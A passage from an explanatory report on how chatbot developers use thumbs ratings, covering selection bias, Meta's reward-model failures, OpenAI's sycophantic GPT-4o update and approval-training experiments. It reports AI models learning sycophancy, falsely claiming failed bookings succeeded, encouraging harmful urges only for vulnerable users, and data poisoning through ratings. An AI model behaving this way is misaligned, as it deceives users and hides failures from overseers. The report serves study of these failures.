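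To make this correction, the developer needs to know what kind of context each rating came from. A label such as "in a hurry" would be enough, so the developer wouldn't have to keep the whole transcript. But a person or program must first read the conversation to assign the label, and the developer must know in advance which differences between contexts matter.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of conversations from the WildChat collection, found that the shares of different topics shifted substantially over time, with more conversational, reflective and personal use alongside practical tasks. Translation chats averaged 1.35 turns and image requests 1.08, while chats about learning and advice were longer. Without the conversation, someone reading a rating of a translation may therefore be missing little more than the request, but a rating late in a long conversation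 about a personal problem could depend on everything before it.

Satisfaction also varies with the task. A study of ChatGPT use quoted in National Review compared "Asking" (requests for information or advice) with "Doing" (requests to produce something, such as text or code). It found that Asking was growing faster and scored higher both in direct user feedback and on an automatic measure of satisfaction. If users gave a thumbs up to 90% of rated answers when asking and 80% when doing, a rise in asking from 50% to 70% of ratings would lift the overall share of thumbs up from 85% to 87% without any improvement in the model.

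Random trials avoid much of this problem. When a company randomly assigns users to the old or new model, as OpenAI does before a general release, both groups should bring a similar mix of requests, which makes the totals comparable. However, the result applies only to that mix, and a new model with a better total can still be worse for some groups of users.

### Ratings without transcripts in government clouds

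When users of Microsoft's services for the United States government rate a response, Microsoft does not collect the prompt or the response. The default setting, called "restricted" feedback, does not allow written comments, but administrators can switch to "verbatim" feedback, which does.

*Strengthening Microsoft 365 and Copilot in Government Clouds with In-Product User Feedback* (jacobcamp, 2026), a post on Microsoft's public sector blog, says that restricted feedback can reveal broad trends and "supports aggregate experience analysis", while verbatim feedback helps engineers understand how particular features behave in government clouds. Microsoft recommends verbatim feedback to administrators who need "richer scenario context".

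If one department's thumbs-down rate for Microsoft Copilot jumps on the day of an update, Microsoft has a reason to investigate, but the department might also have started using Copilot for a harder task that day. A category such as "inaccurate" narrows the possible causes, and a user's comment could identify the fault. But without the prompt and response, an engineer cannot check whether the user was right or run the same request on a repaired version of Copilot.

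Microsoft does not publish a comparison of how quickly it fixes faults in its government and commercial products. That comparison would be the most direct evidence of how much the missing transcripts hinder those fixes.

### What Meta found in emoji reactions

The opposite approach is to train a program to predict ratings from the whole conversation. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026, reports on this approach in a product with millions of users. It covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The thumbs in this study are emoji reactions to a character's last message, not clicks on a feedback button. People use the same emoji to reply to friends, so some reactions may be part of the conversation instead of a judgement for the developer.

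Meta tested five signals: a thumbs up, a thumbs down, a "love" reaction, a written comment, and whether the user continued the chat within ten minutes. For most signals, it trained a classifier on real chats to predict whether the signal would occur. The input was the hidden instructions, the character's description, the conversation so far and the model's response. Meta tried the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of its Llama 3.1 model and mostly used the smaller one.

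Meta's thumbs-up predictor used 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for no thumbs up, so a 0 could come from someone who hated the message or from someone who liked it and kept typing without rating it. In the thumbs classifier described in the previous section, by contrast, 0 meant a thumbs down.

In a small study, the predicted chances of a thumbs up and of a continued chat agreed closely with Meta's main reward model, which Meta had trained on paid annotators' choices between pairs of responses. Both predictions also rose from version 7 to version 12. But when Meta looked more closely, it found four biases.

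Users often gave no thumbs up to an early clarifying question but reacted to the concrete answer that came later. The predictors therefore scored long answers higher than questions. In the recipe chat, a user might not react to "Do you have any allergies?" but give a thumbs up to the recipe that depends on the reply. A model trained on the predictors' scores could learn to skip clarifying questions.

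People also often gave a thumbs up at the end of a chat, where messages such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model trained to predict thumbs up can therefore score polite messages highly even when politeness isn't why people were satisfied. Meta linked this effect to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between tasks, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A model that predicts these reactions could therefore do well by recognising the task, without learning to tell a good response from a bad one.

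Finally, the predictors relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier messages. A cheerful user is likely to react well to the next response whatever its quality, just as the user with the allergy might give a thumbs down to a correct baking time.

The last two biases exist because the predictors were given the conversation. Context can explain a rating, but a program that only has to predict the rating may rely on the context and ignore the answer. One check is to change the answer and keep the rest of the conversation the same. If the predictor gives nearly the same score to a good recipe and a dangerous one, it has probably learned to recognise conversations with happy users.

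Meta had similar trouble comparing its main reward model's scores across conversations. Longer chats got systematically lower scores, regardless of difficulty. When Meta selected the lowest-scoring prompts to find hard ones, role-play and romantic prompts appeared four times too often. It switched to selecting prompts where the scores of several responses varied widely, so that it was comparing scores within the same conversation.

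The company gives no figures for the four biases, so it is unclear which had the largest effect. Some may also be weaker with ordinary assistants, because few people say goodnight to them.

### The failure of version 12

Meta became more cautious about optimising for any learned score after a separate failure. To compare a new model with the previous one, it had its reward models pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Version 12, released in November 2024, won 70.7% of these comparisons on prompts from the public, but only 43.7% on prompts from Meta's internal testing. Version 12 brought almost no gain in a seven-day trial with real users.

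The table gives the results for version 12 and the versions around it. Breadth measures how regularly people used the characters, and depth measures how much people used them, counting only those who used them at all. Both figures are percentage changes from the model in use at the time.

| Version | Wins on public prompts | Wins on internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
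| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Meta concluded that training had pushed version 12 towards responses that the reward model scored highly but could not judge reliably. It then set a 65% limit on the win rate, with a target of 60%, and reported that later versions stayed within the limit. By Meta's own figures, version 14 exceeded the limit, yet it had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11.

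Meta blamed Version 12's failure on the reward model in general, so the failure doesn't isolate the effect of thumb ratings. Still, together with the four biases, it explains why Meta uses the thumbs-up and continued-chat predictors only to help rank responses for rejection sampling, and not in reinforcement learning.

A biased score does less harm in that role than in reinforcement learning. The predictor can only choose among responses that existing models have written, and other scores also affect the choice. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model in whatever direction raises the score, so a slight preference for flattery can grow with each round of training.

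Both measures in the trials concern engagement, which can differ from quality because people may spend more time with a character that flatters them. Meta's results show how well the scores predicted use of its product, but not how well they predicted whether a response was true or good for the user.

### What a written comment adds

Users often explain what went wrong in their next message. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* measured how much such an explanation adds when the conversation is already available. Its main experiment used an OpenAI model's answers to 500 difficult requests, such as programming problems and logic puzzles. Another model then planted errors of four kinds. In one case, it removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account.

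The researchers asked two models to improve the faulty answers, with either no comment or a simulated user comment. The strongest comment explained how to fix the error, a weaker one only described the problem, and the weakest stated only that the answer was wrong. They tested the two weaker comments on smaller samples of 400 faulty answers.

| Comment | Errors fixed by the larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Errors fixed by the smaller model (Qwen3-8B) |
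|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "It is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Description of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A thumbs down with its conversation attached is closest to a bare statement that something is wrong, which gave about a third of the benefit of a full explanation. A rating is therefore useful when a model can search the conversation for the fault, but a sentence from the user explaining the fault is considerably more useful.

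This probably overstates the value of an ordinary thumbs down, because every simulated complaint was true and referred to a planted error. The user who disliked the lasagne answer had no error to report. A model that acted on the complaint might shorten the baking time and make the answer wrong.

The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The larger model resolved 89% of them with the user's comment and 70% without it, while the smaller one resolved 53% and 26%. These figures are less certain, because an AI judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. The judge's agreement with a human check was 0.81 on the planted errors but only 0.24 on the real complaints, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

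Comments are not always easy to find either. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. More than half of these messages contained feedback, mostly negative, under a broad definition that included rephrased requests and requests for missing information. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes other research in which only a minority of messages contained an explicit correction.

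When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same conversations, it found about 36% of the feedback messages, and about 61% of the messages it marked were feedback. The researchers also assumed that each comment was about the latest answer, though they acknowledged that users sometimes mean an earlier one. So a developer with a full transcript can still miss a complaint or attach it to the wrong answer.

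### When comments fail as training data

Training on a comment that improves one answer can make a model worse for other people. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, a vegan recipe is the right correction in that chat. But training the model to give that recipe in reply to the original request would teach it to give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them.

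In the real conversations studied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a model judged that only 47.9% of users' comments should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer checked a sample of the model's judgments and agreed with 86% of them.

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when developers train on comments without separating the two kinds. They took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write replacements. One version used the user's complaint, and the other used only the original request. They fine-tuned two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations for each method. For comparison, they used KTO, which trains only on the labels "good" and "bad". The table shows the results with conversations from WildChat. Higher scores are better, and the two tests use different scales.

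| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Labels only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

MT-Bench has 80 short questions with one follow-up each, while WildBench has longer, more complicated requests from real users. Using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench but worsened them on WildBench. When the conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, using the complaints again worsened both models' results on WildBench and improved only Vicuna's on MT-Bench.

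The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already contain clear instructions, which a model may follow less closely once it has learned to guess at unspoken wishes. The pasta example fits this explanation because the model learns to produce the vegan recipe without seeing the message that asked for it. Keeping the complaint in the training example would avoid that mistake, but the model would then learn to respond to complaints rather than to give a better first answer.

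The weak results for KTO suggest that labels alone are a poor substitute for better answers. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a stronger model wrote the new answers, and the labels were inferred automatically from users' messages rather than collected through buttons.

Researchers disagree about how much of the failure is real. Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of new answer, using a reward model as the judge. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, the answers written with the complaint won 19% of the comparisons when the judge could not see the complaint, and 48% when it could. The 2026 study argues that such judges are biased. Its test used real conversations in which only the revision written with the comment had fixed the problem. An AI judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Judges often rewarded improvements in style over the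 correction the user asked for.

This bias could have lowered the WildBench scores, which also came from an AI judge. But the 2026 study only tested revisions of existing answers and did not train a model on the comments. It is good evidence that comments contain useful information, but much weaker evidence that a developer can train on them without first removing personal preferences.

### What the transcript leaves out

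Even a complete transcript often leaves out why the user asked. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,580 requests from five collections that researchers use to test language models. About 76% were open-ended, 19% depended on opinions or personal values, and 18% lacked essential information, with some requests in more than one group. "Is coffee good for you?" is a clear question, but the best answer depends on whether the person has high blood pressure.

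The researchers supplied the missing background through invented follow-up questions and answers, then asked people and AI models to compare responses. AI judges agreed with each other more often when they saw the background, by 8 to 11 percentage points, even though the responses were the same. Human agreement rose by 3 to 5 points, but those gains could be due to chance because the study used only 100 requests per pair of models.

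The background could also change which model judges preferred. AI judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without the background, but preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46% with it. Human judges still favoured Gemini's original responses when they had the background, and switched to GPT-4o only after both models had also received it and written new responses.

Users usually know their own purpose, so their ratings can reflect something an outside reviewer cannot see. A user with high blood pressure might have a good reason to give a cheerful answer about coffee a thumbs down, but never mention the condition in the chat. A reviewer with only the transcript could easily dismiss that rating as a mistake.

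People also disagree when they read the same conversation. For *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta had three annotators judge the same pairs of responses. A trained reward model agreed with one randomly chosen annotator per pair 59.02% of the time, compared with 59.01% for an untrained one. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. Testing against single judgements had hidden this improvement, and every thumb rating is a single judgement.

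A transcript also usually ends before the user finds out whether the advice worked. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this gap with simulated shoppers. A chatbot was given the features of three products, and the shopper had to rely on it when choosing one. The researchers scored the outcome as 0 if the shopper bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked a feature the shopper needed, and up to 1 if the product was suitable, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option.

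When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after the chat, satisfaction rose steadily while outcomes got worse, eventually scoring below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, when none did. A reviewer with only the transcript would have seen a confident answer and a satisfied customer, but not that the answer was false.

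The researchers then showed the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for the rating. The chatbot trained on these ratings produced better outcomes and higher satisfaction, and it said that none of the televisions had 8K. A language model played the shopper in training, but the researchers also found both improvements in a study with real people.

Chatbots usually show the thumbs up and thumbs down buttons as soon as an answer appears. In the 40-message chat, the user presses thumbs up on a recipe they have not yet cooked. If the dish turns out badly, they may complain in a new conversation or not at all, and the feedback record will still contain a thumbs up.

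## Why ratings can mislead even with the conversation attached

Even with the transcript attached, ratings can mislead developers because users rate only a small share of answers, and the conversations they rate differ from the rest. Users can also like an answer that is false or bad for them.

### The answers that nobody rates

Selection bias occurs when rated conversations differ systematically from unrated ones. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 answers, and 1,000 of them are bad. Users who got a good answer press thumbs up 0.2% of the time, and users who got a bad one press thumbs down 3% of the time. The developer receives 9,000 × 0.2% = 18 thumbs up and 1,000 × 3% = 30 thumbs down. So 62.5% of the ratings are negative, although only 10% of the answers are bad.

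A developer who knows both rates can undo the distortion by dividing by them: 18 ÷ 0.002 = 9,000 good answers and 30 ÷ 0.03 = 1,000 bad ones. To estimate the share of bad answers, it is enough to know k, the number of times likelier a dissatisfied user is to press a button than a satisfied one. With U thumbs up and D thumbs down, the estimate is:

share of bad answers = D ÷ (D + kU)

In the example k is 15, but a developer who doesn't know this could get very different results from the same 48 ratings.

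| Assumed value of k | Estimated share of bad answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 15 | 10% |
| 30 | 5.3% |

The ratings fit all four rows equally well. Reading the 48 transcripts would help the developer find out what went wrong in 30 answers, but not how many of the other 9,952 answers were bad. To estimate that number, someone would have to check a random sample of all the answers. A sample of 500 would put the share of bad answers at about 10%, give or take 2.6 percentage points. However, the developer would need permission to examine chats whose users never pressed a button.

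k can also change while the model stays the same. If a larger thumbs up button doubled the rate at which satisfied users click it to 0.4%, the developer would receive 36 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. Thumbs down would fall from 62.5% to 45% of ratings, even though the answers hadn't improved.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested how much of this bias statistics can correct. They took a public collection of answers scored by GPT-4, treated the scores as the truth, and simulated users who rated selectively. Their method sorts conversations by topic, estimates answer quality for each topic, and weights each estimate by the topic's share of all conversations, not its share of ratings.

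The researchers varied the strength of the simulated bias from 1:1 to 30:1. The plain average of the ratings was off from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. The method was off by only 4 to 13 points when it used rough prior knowledge of how often users respond. Versions without that knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points, little better than the plain average.

Sorting by topic requires the text of unrated conversations as well as rated ones, and it corrects only for differences between topics. Within each topic, dissatisfied users may still be more likely to rate. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can get the missing knowledge from their own feedback, using how often users give a thumbs up and how far thumbs down outnumber thumbs up. But those counts depend on the quality of the answers as well as on users' habits. In the example above, thumbs down outnumber thumbs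 up by only 1.7 to 1, while k is 15.

The paper also cites a real deployment in which quality appeared to be 34% based on the ratings and 83% after correction. The corrected figure is itself an estimate, and it comes from an earlier publication of the same method.

### What 372 developers rated and what they wrote

Ratings can be about as rare in a real product as in the example. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google's own programmers use. They randomly chose 372 developers who had made more than ten requests during nine weeks in spring 2025. These developers had about 6,300 conversations, with roughly 36,000 turns in total. The developers rated about 200 turns (0.6%), spread across about 2% of the conversations.

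The researchers then looked for implicit feedback by having Gemini 1.5 Flash classify the mood of each message that followed an answer. Programmers often paste error messages into a chat, and the model tended to misclassify these as complaints, so the researchers added a second step to separate the pasted text from the user's own words. About 7% of turns were classified as negative and 1% as positive. This gave the researchers a signal for about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the thumbs did.

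They checked the accuracy of the method in three ways:

- They compared it with thumb ratings. Only 32 turns had both a rating and a clearly positive or negative mood, but the two agreed more often than chance would explain.
- Two researchers labelled samples of 50 messages for each kind of mood. Their agreement with each other was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The program matched their final label in 75% of cases, with 85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones.
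- They tested whether a developer's average mood in one four-week period went with using the assistant again in the next. The correlation was 0.15, which is weak.

The hand-labelled sample contained equal numbers of each kind of message, but in real use, neutral messages outnumber the others by about nine to one. If the program labelled even 2% of neutral messages as complaints, about a fifth of the messages it labelled as complaints would be neutral.

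A user's mood also reflects how they saw the answer. A developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they misunderstood, or pleased with one that has a subtle error. Stress and personality affect the tone too. Everyone in the study also worked at the same company.

Implicit feedback has its own selection bias. In about a third of the conversations, the developer wrote only one message, so there was no reaction to classify. Some of these developers probably got what they needed, while others may have given up. The study also left out developers who made ten or fewer requests, which could include people who disliked the assistant and stopped using it.

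Complaints also outnumber praise in ordinary chats. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 exchanges from WildChat and found that about 82% of users' next messages were neutral and 17% contained negative feedback, which leaves about 1% for praise. Most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. Some complaints were unjustified, such as those from users whose sensitive requests the model had rightly refused. WildChat's users are a selected group, because they got free access to the models in exchange for sharing their logs, as Liu and colleagues note. People with private matters to discuss may have stayed away.

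### Who gives feedback

An early survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, conducted in May 2023, asked 526 ChatGPT users about their feedback. It found that 76% had pressed a thumbs up or thumbs down button and 29% had written a comment. Daily users were more likely to use the buttons, and people who had worked with AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, though both links were weak. More than three quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men.

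The 76% is not an estimate of how many ChatGPT users rate answers, because the researchers were looking for people who had given feedback and recruited many of them through a screening survey that asked about it. More than half of those who had pressed a thumb said they did so about half the time or more when they used ChatGPT, a far higher rate than in Google's logs. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that their sample does not represent ChatGPT users in general.

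The survey also found that concern about social or ethical problems was the least common listed motive among people who had written comments, well behind wanting to contribute to AI development. Of 78 respondents who had never given feedback through the interface, about a third did not know they could. This suggests that a developer relying on feedback from a group like this would learn more about bugs than about harms, and mostly from enthusiasts.

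### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even if every user rated every answer, which would remove selection bias, the ratings would show only what people liked. They can reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Users may give a sycophantic answer a thumbs up because they enjoy it or can't tell that it's wrong.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

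In its longer account, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. The honest answer scores higher if only the primary signal counts, but if the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering answer has the higher combined score whenever the thumbs signal makes up more than 40% of the total weight.

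OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. Its automated evaluations found no serious problem, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

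The A/B tests were a poor safeguard against flattery because their measures included thumb ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would likely do well on these tests.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment in which each change "may have played a part", and said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. It did not report a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much of the problem came from thumbs.

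### How training enlarges a small preference

Users don't need to prefer flattery strongly for training to produce a lot of it. Reinforcement learning usually balances two aims, raising the reward and staying close to the original model. Suppose a model can either agree with a user's false belief or correct it, and the reward model scores agreement higher by a fixed amount, d. In the standard formula for this kind of training, the odds of agreement become:

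new odds = old odds × e^(βd)

Here β is the strength of the training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this kind of model to study how training on human preferences can make a chatbot more likely to endorse false beliefs.

If the original model agrees 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and the reward model's preference for agreement, d, is 0.5, weak training with β at 1 raises the rate of agreement to 29%. With the same d, the rate reaches 65% at β = 4 and 93% at β = 8. Rejection sampling can have a similar effect, because generating more answers makes it more likely that the highest-scoring one agrees.

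### Experiments with simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on what a model learns when it trains on little besides approval. The researchers used KTO to repeatedly fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The experiments covered 28 kinds of situation in four groups, with about 128,000 different openings.

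| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge | Support for the urge | To encourage it, including drug use and violence |
| A booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | No mention of the error | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A good mood later in the chat, after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
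| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the first version of the experiment, every user's approval encouraged it. The researchers then repeated the therapy chats with only 2% of users giving such approval. The model learned to recognise these users from details in their background, and encouraged their harmful urges while behaving properly with everyone else.

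Random checks could miss a fault like this. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts has a 13% chance of seeing none from vulnerable users. Published tests for sycophancy and toxic language also often showed little change in the trained models.

Two safeguards had mixed results. The researchers added examples from safety training, which made up as much as 75% of the data in some runs, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats. It did improve the model's scores on the published tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by mentioning the weather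 at their destination.

Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But the researchers used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour, and they describe the situation in the third row as unrealistic. The results are strong evidence that models will learn to exploit this kind of approval during training if it exists, but they can't show how many people give it.

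Later work varied the source of approval. El and Zou (2025) reported in *Moloch's Bargain* that misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what people intend, also emerged when models competed for audiences. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, the chatbot could raise the ratings it got straight after a chat by creating false expectations of how the purchase would turn out.

### Claude conversations that people rated highly

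In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations with Claude for a related problem they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads someone to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their own values. Transcripts rarely show whether this happened, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential for it.

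They first had an AI model assess 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential was rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, by Anthropic's estimate. In severe cases involving false beliefs, Claude endorsed users' stories of persecution or claims to be a prophet, with replies such as "CONFIRMED".

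The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations partly because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary chats. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment and in every subject area.

The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs of actual harm. If users had apparently adopted value judgements that weren't their own, or acted against their own values, the share of thumbs up fell below average. Some had sent a message Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it. The method partly explains the fall, because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. But when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, the share of thumbs up stayed above average,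 since people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.

The study does not show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. It also treats each rating as applying to the whole conversation, although the user may have been rating only one reply. On a four-level scale, the AI model's assessments were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time.

Selection bias also makes the trend over time hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose during the year, especially after May 2025. Claude may have become worse in this respect, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers also suggest that better models could have reduced complaints about simple failures, which would raise the share even if the number of worrying conversations stayed the same.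 For example, 50 worrying conversations are 5% of 1,000 rated conversations, but 7.1% if 300 complaints about simple failures disappear.

The researchers separately tested whether a reward model at Anthropic also gave higher scores to the kind of answers users preferred. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring one. This hardly changed how often the answer was disempowering. That result is better than the raw thumb ratings would suggest, but it also means the reward model didn't reliably steer Claude away from such answers.

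### When a model learns from thanks

People sometimes thank an assistant that has failed. *Learning through Discernment* tested what this does over time to a model that learns from users' reactions. The model attempted tasks by day and fine-tuned itself each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. The study covers 127 runs lasting up to a year, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters.

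In the main task, the 0.6-billion-parameter model bought products in a simulated online shop for a simulated customer. It scored about 13 out of 100 before training. A separate program selected attempts for training based on each customer's reaction. The table compares training with two versions of this program to training on the true outcome, with five runs of each.

| How the system chose lessons | Score on day 14 | Score on day 60 |
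|---|---|---|
| True outcome | About 63 | About 62 |
| Program that often took polite thanks for approval | 55 and 57 in two runs, after three collapsed to 0–3 on day 1 | Not tested |
| Program that first required a clear verdict | 53–60 in four runs, 0 in the fifth | 9–22 in four runs, 0 in the fifth |

Each of the three collapsed runs in the second row had learned from one to three polite farewells on its first night. In one of these conversations, the model had bought nothing, and the customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. The stricter program mistook only 1.0% of such farewells and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier program. But it also missed more real approval, so the model got only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when it learned from true outcomes. The model's scores declined after two weeks even though most of its lessons were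 correct, and the study does not establish why.

A second task placed the model in customer service, where the simulated customer could not see whether the company's database had really changed. The stricter program correctly recognized the customers' thanks, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Training on customers' reactions lowered the larger model's exam score from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, so misleading reactions don't explain the whole fall. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where the final score was 35% after training on true outcomes and 2% after training on reactions.

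Across 97 of the shopping runs, final scores tended to be lower when a larger share of the lessons were failed attempts (correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, because all the runs started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs that learned from customers' reactions had a failed attempt among that night's lessons, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below.

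A commercial chatbot would probably not collapse because of a single thank-you, since its developer trains on data from many people and checks each version before releasing it. The study also used simulated customers and very small models, and the shopping model mostly learned to complete a purchase instead of giving up. The customer-service result is the most relevant to thumbs ratings because it doesn't depend on misreading the customers, who were sincerely satisfied with work that had failed.

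### Ratings meant to mislead

Some ratings may be dishonest. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single ordinary user's ratings can plant false content in a model trained on user feedback, although the study tested only models with about 7 billion parameters in simulated training. A company could limit how much any one account contributes to the training data, but it would have to do so before de-linking ratings from accounts, while it can still tell which ratings came from the same user.

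### Checking approval against other evidence

Developers can combine thumbs with other signals, as Meta does in *CharacterFlywheel*, so that they don't train the model on approval alone. This helps only if another signal penalises flattery strongly enough to outweigh the thumbs. OpenAI was already combining several signals when the GPT-4o update made the model too flattering.

Feedback collected later can catch advice that pleased the user and then failed. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. For a recipe, this could mean asking the next day how the meal turned out. The fall in ratings among Claude users who regretted their actions supports the idea. Later feedback would help less when users have false beliefs, because they may remain satisfied for as long as they hold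 them.

Trained annotators have less reason to reward flattery, because the model isn't flattering them. They are also harder to manipulate individually. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, whereas a user's messages may reveal what that user wants to hear. But annotators can be fooled too, and they don't know the user's circumstances. Having them judge real conversations also means letting them read those conversations.

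Reviewers who read transcripts can catch flattery that a count of thumbs hides. For example, they can see that a satisfied user was reacting to Claude answering a persecution story with "CONFIRMED". In the booking experiment, the user saw only a cheerful confirmation, but a reviewer whose transcript included the tool's error message would know the confirmation was false. This is one of the better arguments for sharing the context along with the rating, including parts that never appeared on the user's screen.

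AI reviewers can handle far more transcripts than people can, but they are worse at spotting the faults that are hardest for a model to fix. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* tested this by having a model choose between a corrected answer and one that was still wrong. The model chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the fault without the user's comment, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the comment.

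OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about GPT-4o could have stopped the update.

Which transcripts are reviewed matters as much as who reviews them. Someone who enjoys being flattered is unlikely to press thumbs down, so a developer who reads only the thumbs-down conversations will rarely see flattery. Reviewers also need to read conversations with a thumbs up and a random sample of unrated ones. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations did not depend on ratings, and its software grouped and summarised the conversations so that researchers did not have to read any individual user's chat.
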